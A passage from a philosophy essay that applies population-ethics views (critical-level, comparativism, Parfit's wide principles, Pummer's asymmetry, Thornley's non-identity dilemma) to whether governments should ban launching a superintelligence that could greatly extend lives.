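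Growth on that scale would take more than a thousand years. Steele, in *Science says we could “cure” ageing. But should we?*, reports that if old age had stopped killing people in 2025, the population would be about 16% larger by 2050. In Wareham's model of slowed ageing with births at replacement level, a population of 10,000 rises to about 12,500 and then stops growing. Fertility matters more than either figure suggests. *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, an advocacy essay by More, cites projections that the world's population will peak between the mid-2060s and the 2080s. If people then have too few children to fill the available room, someone who lives to 300 does not displace anyone.

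Superintelligence could also raise the limit on population, by producing more food and energy or by making it possible to settle other planets. Room for a hundred billion people instead of ten billion would multiply total wellbeing by ten, however long each person lived. On the total view, losing that room would be a much stronger reason to regret a ban than losing long lives.

Lewis argues in *How much life does a man need?* that physics allows only a finite amount of life in the universe, even if people spread to other stars or run minds on computers. If so, a higher limit would only postpone the choice between longer lives and more lives, though perhaps for so long that the choice should have little influence on what anyone does in 2030.

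### A critical level would have to be very high

Most people would rather save a child's life than let her die and have another baby, even if the second child would enjoy just as many good years. A critical level seems to explain this. Arrhenius (2008), in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, tests the explanation on a simplified case. In one outcome, five billion people live for 100 years, and then another five billion do. In the other, the first five billion live for 200 years and nobody replaces them. Every year is equally good. The critical-level view ranks the second outcome higher because it deducts the critical level once per life, and the second outcome has five billion lives instead of ten billion.

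Arrhenius thinks the critical-level view gives the right answer for the wrong reason. He suggests that replacement bothers people because it leaves somebody worse off and benefits nobody, since the new child would have lost nothing by never existing. But the critical-level view would favour 200-year lives even if entirely different people lived in the two outcomes and nobody could be worse off in either. It would also count ten billion people whom a superintelligence tormented for 1,400 years each as a better outcome than 175 billion tormented for eighty years each, although the total torment is the same.

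The critical level would also have to be very high. Suppose a couple's daughter will live eighty very good years if they have no more children. If they have another baby, the baby will live eighty such years and the daughter only forty-one. With a critical level of 40, having the baby is worth 41 (1 for the daughter plus 40 for the baby), and not having it is worth 40. This implies that the couple should have the baby and let their daughter die at forty-one. Only a critical level above 41 would favor not having the baby.

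A level of 20 was enough to favour long lives in the fixed-population example, but it is far too low to protect the daughter. A level high enough to protect her implies that adding a life of forty very good years makes the world worse. A large enough population of people with such lives would then be worse than any given population in agony. Arrhenius calls this the Very Sadistic Conclusion and rejects the view because of it.

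The couple's case may not be a fair test. Krister Bykvist, whom Arrhenius cites, thinks our reaction to it reflects the special duties parents have to children they already have. Governments may have comparable duties to Leo that they don't have to people who haven't been conceived. Such duties would give governments a reason to save him without showing that a world of long lives is better.

### Counting the harm to people who lose years

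Comparativism, as Arrhenius calls it, is meant to include the missing reason directly. On this view, an outcome is better if it contains more welfare and worse if people in it are worse off than they could have been, but never existing doesn't count as a harm.

In the fixed-population example, the first ten billion people exist in both futures. If they live for 80 years when they could have lived for 1,400, they each lose 1,320 units. If each lost unit counts as one unit of harm, the future with short lives is worth 0.8 trillion (14 − 13.2) and the future with long lives is worth 14 trillion. Counting losses this way seems to explain why Leo's death would be worse than a stranger's never being born.

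It does not help Ben, because when the people in two outcomes are entirely different, comparativism gives the same answer as the total view. If the fixed population continued for another 1,400 years and the two futures had no people in common, long and short lives in that second period would be equally good.

To account for risk, Arrhenius considers measuring harm by expected welfare, as Roberts does. On that measure, the ban doesn't count as harming Leo if the launch has only a minute chance of success.

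Arrhenius finds that comparativism can still recommend large losses for existing people. Suppose ten people can have lives worth 10 each, for a total of 100. Or they can have short lives worth 1 each, alongside 200 extra people whose lives are also worth 1. Comparativism subtracts the 90 units the ten lose, so the second outcome is worth 10 − 90 + 200 = 120 and ranks higher. If losses count for more, adding more extra people produces the same result.

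One could avoid this by saying that no amount of extra welfare outweighs a harm to someone who could have done better. But then sparing one existing person a single pinprick would matter more than whether a vast number of later people had excellent lives or lives barely worth living. Arrhenius also describes an energy policy that lengthens existing people's lives but produces waste that shortens the lives of people who would not otherwise exist. Without the policy, different people would live later, and everyone would have equally long lives. Comparativism supports the policy even when its benefits and burdens are equal. Arrhenius therefore rejects comparativism too, because it hardly supports life extension if it gives harm a small weight and has absurd results if it gives harm an overwhelming weight.

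### Ten chances at seventy years

Lewis thinks we should prefer the extra people, because he is a prioritarian and counts possible people as having nothing yet. If a life's value is measured by the square root of its length, 175 billion lives of eighty years are worth about four times as much as ten billion lives of 1,400. Lewis therefore treats priority for the worse off as a reason not to extend lives at all, whereas Bostrom used it as a reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

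Lewis imagines ten possible people who don't know which of them will exist. They can choose either one life of 700 years or ten lives of 70 years each. Anyone cautious would prefer a certain 70 years to a one-in-ten chance of 700. The difficulty is that ten existing people could reasonably fear losing this lottery, but if the other nine never exist, there is nobody who has lost it. Lewis replies that a benevolent guardian, choosing for a possible person's sake, would want her to have a good life rather than none. Someone who thinks only existing people have interests will deny that the guardian has anybody to protect.

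Lewis's principle also seems to favour ever shorter lives, since it ranks two lives of forty years above one of eighty, and four of twenty above both. He answers that childhood is partly an investment in adult life, so lives that end too soon waste it. That is plausible, and it means the principle would not favour a world where everyone dies in early childhood. But he concedes that the best lifespan may be shorter than our natural one, which many readers will take as evidence against the principle.

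### Is death worse than never being born?

The case of a six-year-old with leukaemia makes the problem harder for anyone who is content with replacement. If doctors save her and she lives to eighty, she takes up another 74 years in a full world, which could have been nearly all of someone else's life. If all years are equally good, the total is no higher than if she had died and another child had taken her place. On Lewis's square-root measure, saving her is worse than replacing her, because it adds about 6.5 while a new person who lives for 74 years adds 8.6. Yet, as Wareham notes, citing David Gems, reductions in infant mortality have greatly increased the population, and nobody calls them undesirable.

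The obvious explanation is that the girl loses something by dying, while a child who is never conceived loses nothing. In a passage Arrhenius quotes, the philosopher John Broome points out that if a person had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". Singer makes a similar point when he remarks that only people who are born know what they are losing, but knowledge can't be essential, because a baby who dies doesn't know either. Death is a loss because there is someone who would have had the years that were lost. The girl's death also causes grief, may follow months of pain, and ends her life after the childhood that was meant to prepare her for the rest of it.

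None of this shows that each additional century of life is equally important. Broome himself is unsure we would think it better to give a hundred-year-old another hundred years than to have a new person live for a hundred. Someone with a full life behind her can still lose a great deal by dying, but the contrast with the six-year-old suggests that the size of the loss doesn't depend only on the number of years missed. In *Longevity*, MacLean (2024) sees no reason to think a society is better if the same amount of life is divided among fewer people, and therefore no justification for rich countries to spend health budgets on extending the normal lifespan.

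Under a ban, the woman who dies at sixty in 2150 misses perhaps twenty-five ordinary years. In a full world, giving her those years would displace less than a third of an eighty-five-year life, while giving Ana the 215 extra years that Ben has would displace two and a half such lives. The case for cures is therefore much less vulnerable to Singer's argument than the case for radical life extension. Curing a painful disease also makes people's years better, which is a benefit according to every impersonal view considered here.

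Extending a life can also change the average quality of its years. If doctors cure a patient's cancer at eighty-five and she dies of something else after three frail years, the cure lowers that average. A treatment that kept her as fit as a forty-year-old for another century might raise it.

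## Do views between the two camps change the verdict?

Ruth and Leo exist whether or not governments adopt the ban, so they can lose cures in the ordinary sense, but Ana can't, because Ben would have lived in her place. A strict person-affecting view counts only losses like Ruth and Leo's. Parfit argues that it makes no difference who would have existed, at least when the same number of people would exist either way, and he tests this with a case about two medical programmes.

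### The Two Medical Programmes

Two rare conditions that a woman can have, J and K, cause the same disability in her child. The disability isn't trivial, but life with it is well worth living. Doctors can treat J during pregnancy, and the child is then born healthy. They can't treat K, but it always disappears within two months, so a woman who has it can wait and conceive a different, healthy child. There is only enough money to test for one condition. Testing for either would mean 1,000 more healthy births and 1,000 fewer births of disabled children each year.

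If the government cancels the tests for J, 1,000 children a year will have a disability that doctors would have cured, so the decision is worse for them. If it cancels the tests for K, just as many children will be disabled, but they would never have existed if the tests had gone ahead. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile, a position he calls the No-Difference View. The two groups of disabled children are equally badly off, and he doesn't think being curable gives the first group a stronger claim. If testing for K would help in a few more cases, he would choose it.

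Suppose a ban leaves a million people of Leo's age to die of cancer at sixty. It also leads to a million later people dying of cancer at sixty, whereas without the ban a million different people would have lived to eighty. By Parfit's reasoning, these two effects are equally bad.

Both programmes are safe, but superintelligence may not be. Parfit also supposes that testing can't begin for a year, so none of the children have been conceived when the government decides, whereas Ruth is already alive. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) allows that whether someone already exists may affect what we should do. In his example, Jack is seventy and about to die. We can either give him one more year or ensure that a future person who will live to eighty is born instead of someone else who would live to sixty. Parfit thinks the second choice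 has the better outcome, but he finds it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack anyway, much as parents ought to save their own child rather than several strangers. He also warns that if every generation favours itself in this way, together they might wreck the Earth.

A government can therefore accept the No-Difference View about outcomes and still give Ruth priority over Ana. This doesn't settle whether it should adopt a ban, because Leo is also alive and may stand to lose more than he gains from a launch.

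### Counting only some people

On person-affecting views, as Elliott Thornley explains in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, how much a person's welfare matters depends on when she exists or on whether she would exist anyway. The simplest version counts only people alive now. In 2030 it counts Ruth and Leo but no one born later, so its verdict on the ban is the one already worked out for existing people.

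This version excludes too many people. It excludes even the people whom Parfit's lazy technician harmed, because they weren't yet alive when he failed to check the tank. It also gives Ana no weight in 2030 but full weight in 2180.

We could instead count everyone who will exist whatever we choose. The technician's victims then count, and so do the children already conceived when the ban begins, but Ana still doesn't. This version also ignores the misery of people we create. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a button that creates Zeke, who will suffer for sixty years with no happiness. Pressing it is clearly wrong, but Zeke wouldn't exist otherwise, so on this view his suffering doesn't count. For the same reason, the suffering of digital minds wouldn't count against a launch that filled the world with them. Anyone who thinks such a launch would be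 terrible for those minds has to count some people whose existence depends on the choice.

### Narrow and wide views

Parfit's last essay, submitted in 2017, begins with people who discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. The gamble in Bostrom's model is similar, since people now alive might live for centuries but might also leave nobody to follow them.

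On a narrow principle, an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for no one. The people who live for a thousand years gain, and nobody else exists to lose, so the principle implies that there is nothing to regret. Parfit thinks this is deeply mistaken, given what later generations could achieve in the next million or billion years.

Parfit proposes a wide principle, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the alternative would have, even if the alternative would have benefited different people. The principle depends on what McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, calls existential benefits, which people receive by being caused to exist with good lives. A common objection is that nothing benefits you unless the alternative would have been worse for you. Parfit replies with the case of Sam, who will suffer for fifty years if he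 exists. Causing Sam to exist harms him, although he would not otherwise have existed to be better off. If a wretched life can be bad for someone in this way, a happy life can be good for someone.

On the narrow principle, the ban is no worse for later generations if it leads to Ana living 85 years instead of Ben living 300. On the wide principle, the ban is worse in one respect, because it benefits Ana less than success would have benefited Ben. Ana still has no complaint on this principle, since she receives a benefit. The wide principle also counts heavily against a failed launch, which benefits no later person.

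Parfit also argues that the wrong doesn't lie in how someone treats the person she creates. In cases like those of the two fourteen-year-old girls, Sarah and Clare each have a child who will die at forty, but only Clare could have waited two months and had a different child who lived to eighty. Most of us think only Clare acts wrongly, yet she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers.

Ana's life under the ban is likewise the same whether or not superintelligence would have succeeded. If the ban was wrong only because superintelligence would have succeeded, it can't have been wrong because it violated Ana's rights or harmed her. The argument is weaker against accounts based on the founders' attitudes, because founders who imposed the ban knowing that a launch was safe would have shown less concern for later people than founders who imposed it fearing extinction.

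David Boonin takes a position between the two principles. He agrees that choices like Clare's make things go worse but denies that they are wrong. He compares them with failing to give a modest sum that would save a distant child's life, which most people consider bad but permissible. Parfit answers that it is wrong to make things go much worse if an alternative is worse for no one, violates no rights and has no other moral flaw. Clare has such an alternative if waiting would make nobody worse off. Founders have one only if a launch would be almost perfectly safe, so Parfit's answer to Boonin rarely implies that a ban is wrong.

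### Benefits to all and benefits to each

Parfit's wide principle could still lead to the repugnant conclusion, so he adopts a Wide Dual Principle. Under this principle, an outcome is better in one way if it gives people a greater total benefit, and better in another if it benefits each person more.

Doubling the number of people at the same level of well-being is an improvement, because the total is greater. Giving the same total to half as many people is also an improvement, because each person gets more. Parfit compares a million people at level 1,000 with a hundred billion at level 1. He thinks the smaller population is better, even though the larger one has a hundred times the total well-being. He finds it harder to choose between some number of people at level 100 and twice as many at level 75.

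This principle gives long lives some of the value that the total view leaves out. In a full world, where longer lives mean fewer people sharing the same number of years, long lives are better because each person benefits more and the total doesn't fall. In the numerical version of Singer's drug, long lives contain 10% less happiness in total but 80% more per person. Parfit would probably favour the drug, since he thinks a much greater benefit to each person can outweigh a slightly greater total benefit.

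Humanity's survival can still matter more than long lives. If ten billion people each live for a thousand years and leave no descendants, they live ten trillion years in total. If humanity instead continues for a million years, with ten billion people alive at any time, the total is a thousand times greater, though each person lives less than a tenth as long. Someone who accepts the Wide Dual Principle can therefore regret that the ban denies people long lives and still oppose a launch likely to end history. But Parfit gives no formula for weighing the two kinds of benefit, and he admits that more complicated arguments for the repugnant conclusion could use the principle as a premise.

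### Giving possible people less weight

It may seem natural to count possible people, but for less than people who exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes McMahan's example of a couple considering a third child. The child's happiness would be an impersonal reason to have it, while the burden on the couple's two existing children would be a person-affecting reason not to. The couple should weigh the two against each other. *Saving Lives vs Creating Lives* similarly combines reasons directed at particular people with undirected ones, and treats the choice between total utilitarianism and narrow views as a false dichotomy.

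How much weight possible people get can matter a great deal to a ban. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average under the ban and 60 after a successful launch, while a failed launch kills everyone. Under the ban, later generations will live 1,000 good years for each person now alive. Let w be the weight of one of those years compared with a year for an existing person, and let k be how many times as good the later generations' future would be after success. Launching is better than never launching if the risk of failure is below

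1 − (40 + 1,000w) ÷ (60 + 1,000wk).

| Weight of later people (w) | Their future is no better after success (k = 1) | Their future is twice as good (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 29% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 46% |
| 1 | 2% | 50% |

If superintelligence wouldn't improve later generations' future, as in a full world where longer lives only mean fewer lives, counting those generations strengthens the case for a ban. Giving them even a tenth of full weight cuts the acceptable risk from 33% to 13%. If their future would be twice as good, counting them raises the acceptable risk. The weight matters much less if success would give existing people 1,400 years, because a weight of a tenth then lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 91%, whether later generations' future would be unchanged or twice as good.

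Parfit objects to any such weighting. Consider three outcomes, with the numbers showing how long each person lives.

| | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | Never exists |
| B | 80 | Never exists | 60 |
| C | Never exists | 60 | 80 |

Tom lives twenty years longer in outcome B than in outcome A, but B has Harry, who lives 60 years, instead of Dick, who lives 80. If a gain to someone who exists in both outcomes counts for more, B is better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B, and A is better than C. Parfit concludes that the weighting can't be right, because it implies that A and B are each better than the other.

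A defender can reply that the weights determine what we should do, not which outcome is best, and that what we should do may depend on our options. Parfit accepts this about acts. If you risk your life to save one stranger when you could have saved two at the same risk, you act wrongly, even though it would have been permissible to stay at home. A government deciding about a ban can therefore give priority to people now alive without ranking every possible world.

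### The Asymmetry

Many people would accept the Asymmetry, the claim that there is a moral reason not to create miserable people but none to create happy ones. On this view, Ben's 300 happy years are no reason to allow superintelligence, and Ana's 85 are no reason to prevent extinction. A supporter of a ban who accepts the Asymmetry has to rely on the harm extinction would do to people who exist whether or not there is a ban, and on the danger that a launch would create misery.

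In *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan thinks this strong version rests on an ad hoc claim about how the good and bad parts of a life have value. If harming people is worse than failing to benefit them, possible happiness might count for less than possible misery, but it would still count for something. The strong version also seems to have the frightening implication that we should prevent later generations from existing, because any long future will contain some miserable people and only misery counts.

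### Pummer's two kinds of reason

Pummer tries to keep the Asymmetry without this implication by distinguishing requiring reasons from permitting reasons. Suppose a boulder is about to crush a stranger. If you can stop it by pressing a button, the stranger's life gives you a requiring reason to do so, and you must. If you can stop it only by putting your legs in its path, the loss of your legs gives you a permitting reason to refuse, though you may still sacrifice them.

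He thinks suffering in a future life gives us a requiring reason not to create it. Happiness gives us no requiring reason to create a life, but it can make creating one permissible. If Amy would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering, her suffering is a reason against creating her, but her happiness is enough to make it permissible. Nobody has to create her, because she would have no complaint if she never existed.

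Now suppose we could instead create Bobby, who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering. Creating Amy would then be wrong, because she would suffer more than Bobby, and since her life would contain no more happiness than his, nothing justifies choosing her. This explains what is wrong in many non-identity cases without claiming that the person created is worse off than she would otherwise have been.

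To apply this to the ban, suppose Ana and Ben each have 85 happy years, but Ana's diseases cause her a year of suffering while Ben suffers for only three months. On Pummer's view, the founders then have a requiring reason to bring about Ben's world, even though he and Ana are different people. If neither of them ever suffered, the founders would have no such reason, even if Ben lived to 300. The view therefore implies that relief from disease can be morally required for whoever is born later, but not extra happiness alone.

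Many readers will still think it wrong to create someone who lives for forty happy years when we could create someone else who lives for sixty. Pummer suspects that they haven't fully imagined lives without suffering. Amy, the person with the shorter life, would have to live without even mild boredom or a frustrated wish, and be content to die at forty. Pummer also considers the view that a life with under fifty years of happiness falls short of an adequate standard, which would give us a reason not to create it. He thinks you may open your fridge even if doing so would somehow create a person on a distant planet who would enjoy one contented day and die peacefully at sunset. The view about an adequate standard would presumably forbid it.

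### When extra years do count

Real lives include suffering, and Pummer adds a principle that gives longer lives more weight than they would otherwise have in his view. He introduces it with a button that saves an existing man, Fred, from breaking his toe and also creates Amy, who will suffer for six months of her life. It seems that you must press the button, yet if Amy's suffering counted in full, you would be free not to, because it is worse than a broken toe. Pummer suggests that the happiness in Amy's own life partly or wholly "silences" the reason her suffering gives against creating her.

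The case for a ban relies on this principle as much as Fred's case does. If a ban saves Leo from extinction, it also allows billions of later people to exist, and nearly all of them will suffer a little. Without silencing, their suffering would count against saving him.

Suppose that without vaccines, many future people will die at forty, and that with them, the same number of different people will live to sixty, with more happiness and the same amount of suffering. Silencing also explains why we should invest in the vaccines. The extra happiness silences part of the reason against creating the people who live to sixty but doesn't weaken the reason against creating those who die at forty, so we are required to invest.

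Longer lives usually contain more suffering. If Ana suffers for a year in all and Ben suffers at the same rate, he will suffer for about 42 months over 300 years. There is a requiring reason to choose his world only if his 215 extra years of happiness silence more than 30 months of that suffering. Pummer doesn't give a rate, but he thinks the longer lives would be required in realistic versions of the vaccine case. The founders can therefore dismiss added years only if those years bring too much suffering or too little happiness, as they might if medicine merely prolonged old age.

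The founders also have a requiring reason to protect Leo. Pummer leaves open how to weigh such a reason against later people's suffering. If a launch carried a 20% risk of extinction, sparing later generations some disease would hardly seem to justify it, but if the risk were one in a million, a permanent ban would be hard to defend on his view.

Pummer sees no moral pressure to settle space if the only effect is more happiness, so he gives no support to launching a superintelligence just to fill the galaxy with happy people. But such happiness might still help make an act permissible. He finds it plausible that we could do something very likely to lead to 10^20 happy people, even if that meant failing to save a hundred people. He doesn't commit himself to this when the chance is only one in a billion. Launching a machine that might kill people is also more serious than failing to save them.

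### Thornley's dilemma

In his 2024 working paper *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues against every view on which creating happy people is optional if all else is equal. He begins with a choice between creating Amy, whose welfare would be 1 (barely good), and creating Bobby, whose welfare would be 100. Views that allow us to create Amy are narrow, and views that require us to create Bobby are wide.

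For narrow views, Thornley adds a third option, in which Amy and Bobby both exist with mediocre lives. He calls this case Expanded Non-Identity.

| | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | Never exists |
| Option 2 | Never exists | 100 |
| Option 3 | 10 | 10 |

If option 1 is still permissible, we may leave Amy at 1 when we could have given her 10, just to avoid adding another good life. If option 3 is permissible, we may reduce Bobby from 100 to 10 to create Amy at 10, which even total utilitarianism forbids because the total falls from 100 to 20. The remaining possibility is that only option 2 is permissible, but then adding option 3, which it would be wrong to choose, has made option 1 wrong too. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie rather than blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he learned that there was also cherry.

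A defender of narrow views can say that the new option matters because it could have given Amy 10, so leaving her at 1 harms her. Thornley credits this reply to Jonas Hertel and answers that it makes Amy's complaint backfire, because she objects to having 1 instead of 10 and the remedy is that she never exists. This answer is strong if her complaint is meant to get her something better, but weaker if it shows only that we can't justify option 1 to her.

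Pummer's view leads to the same third answer if nobody suffers. He holds that an option is wrong if any alternative defeats it, even one that is itself wrong. Option 3 defeats option 1 for Amy's sake, and option 2 defeats option 3 for Bobby's, so only option 2 is permissible. A similar result for the ban would be strange. If both Ana and Ben could somehow exist under a compromise treaty, a ban that was permissible before might become wrong once someone proposed the treaty, even if nobody should sign it.

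Wide views avoid this problem because they already require option 2. They face a difficulty in Two-Shot Non-Identity, where we first decide whether to create Amy at 1 and later decide whether to create Bobby at 100. Each decision seems optional on its own. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, we reach the outcome that wide views forbid in a single choice.

Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby from existing. If wide views allow us to pull both levers one after the other, their defenders have to explain why it becomes wrong to pull both when the levers are tied together. If wide views forbid pulling both in either case, our obligations depend on the distant past. A woman who had a child with a barely good life decades ago would now have to have another child if that child would be happier. And if a woman once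 declined to have a very happy child, it would be wrong for her to have a slightly less happy one today.

Olle Risberg suggested to Thornley that tying the levers does matter, because it takes away the options of creating both people or neither. Thornley replies by imagining four buttons, which create Amy, Bobby, both or neither. By Risberg's reasoning, we may press the button for Amy alone, although we could have created Bobby at 100 instead. Few people attracted to wide views would accept that.

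One can also defend the view that past choices matter by appealing to resolute choice, which means adopting an acceptable long-term plan and keeping to it. Thornley asks for whose sake we would then have to create Bobby. It can't be for Amy's, since she already exists and nothing we do now will change her life. If it is for Bobby's, we would have the same reason even if we had not created Amy. People who judge whole plans may be less troubled by this, because they can say the plan was wrong even if its last step harmed nobody.

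Governments would face a version of the lever problem. Suppose they adopt a ban in 2030, and in 2180 they decline to settle another planet with people who would live to 300. On a permissive wide view, both decisions may be acceptable. But if governments had chosen between Ana's generation and the settlers in a single treaty, the same view would have required them to choose the settlers.

Thornley concludes that we are required to create happy people when all else is equal, and that governments should probably do more to prevent extinction this century. This gives weight both to the generations a ban might save and to those who would benefit from superintelligence. But the requirement to create happy people holds only when all else is equal, which is not the case if launching superintelligence could kill eight billion people.

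### The verdicts compared

The table assumes that a launch would have succeeded, that people now alive would have gained from it, and that Ben's generation would have been as large as Ana's but healthier and longer-lived. If a launch would have killed everyone, the ban would benefit people now alive on every view, and on wide views it would benefit Ana's generation too.

The last two columns concern people like Ana, who would never have existed without the ban. Most of these views don't imply that the founders wronged her, even if they made things worse. Pummer leaves open whether creating Amy instead of Bobby wrongs Amy. Her suffering helps make the act wrong, but her life as a whole gives her no complaint about existing.

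| View | Does the ban cost people now alive? | Is it worse for later generations? | Does its adoption wrong anyone born later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only present people count | Yes | No, because they don't yet count | No |
| Only people who exist whatever we choose count | Yes | No | No |
| Narrow person-affecting view | Yes | No | No |
| Wide person-affecting view, including the Wide Dual Principle | Yes | Yes, because success would have benefited other people more | No |
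| No-Difference View | Yes | Yes, as much as if the same people had lost the cures | No |
| McMahan's mixture of reasons | Yes | Yes, though benefits to possible people may count for less | No |
| The Asymmetry | Yes | Only if it leads to more miserable lives | Only if their lives are miserable |
| Pummer's view | Yes | It leaves them more disease, which we have a requiring reason to prevent; the same usually holds for shorter lives | Left open |
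| Total view | Yes | Yes, if it lowers total well-being | No |
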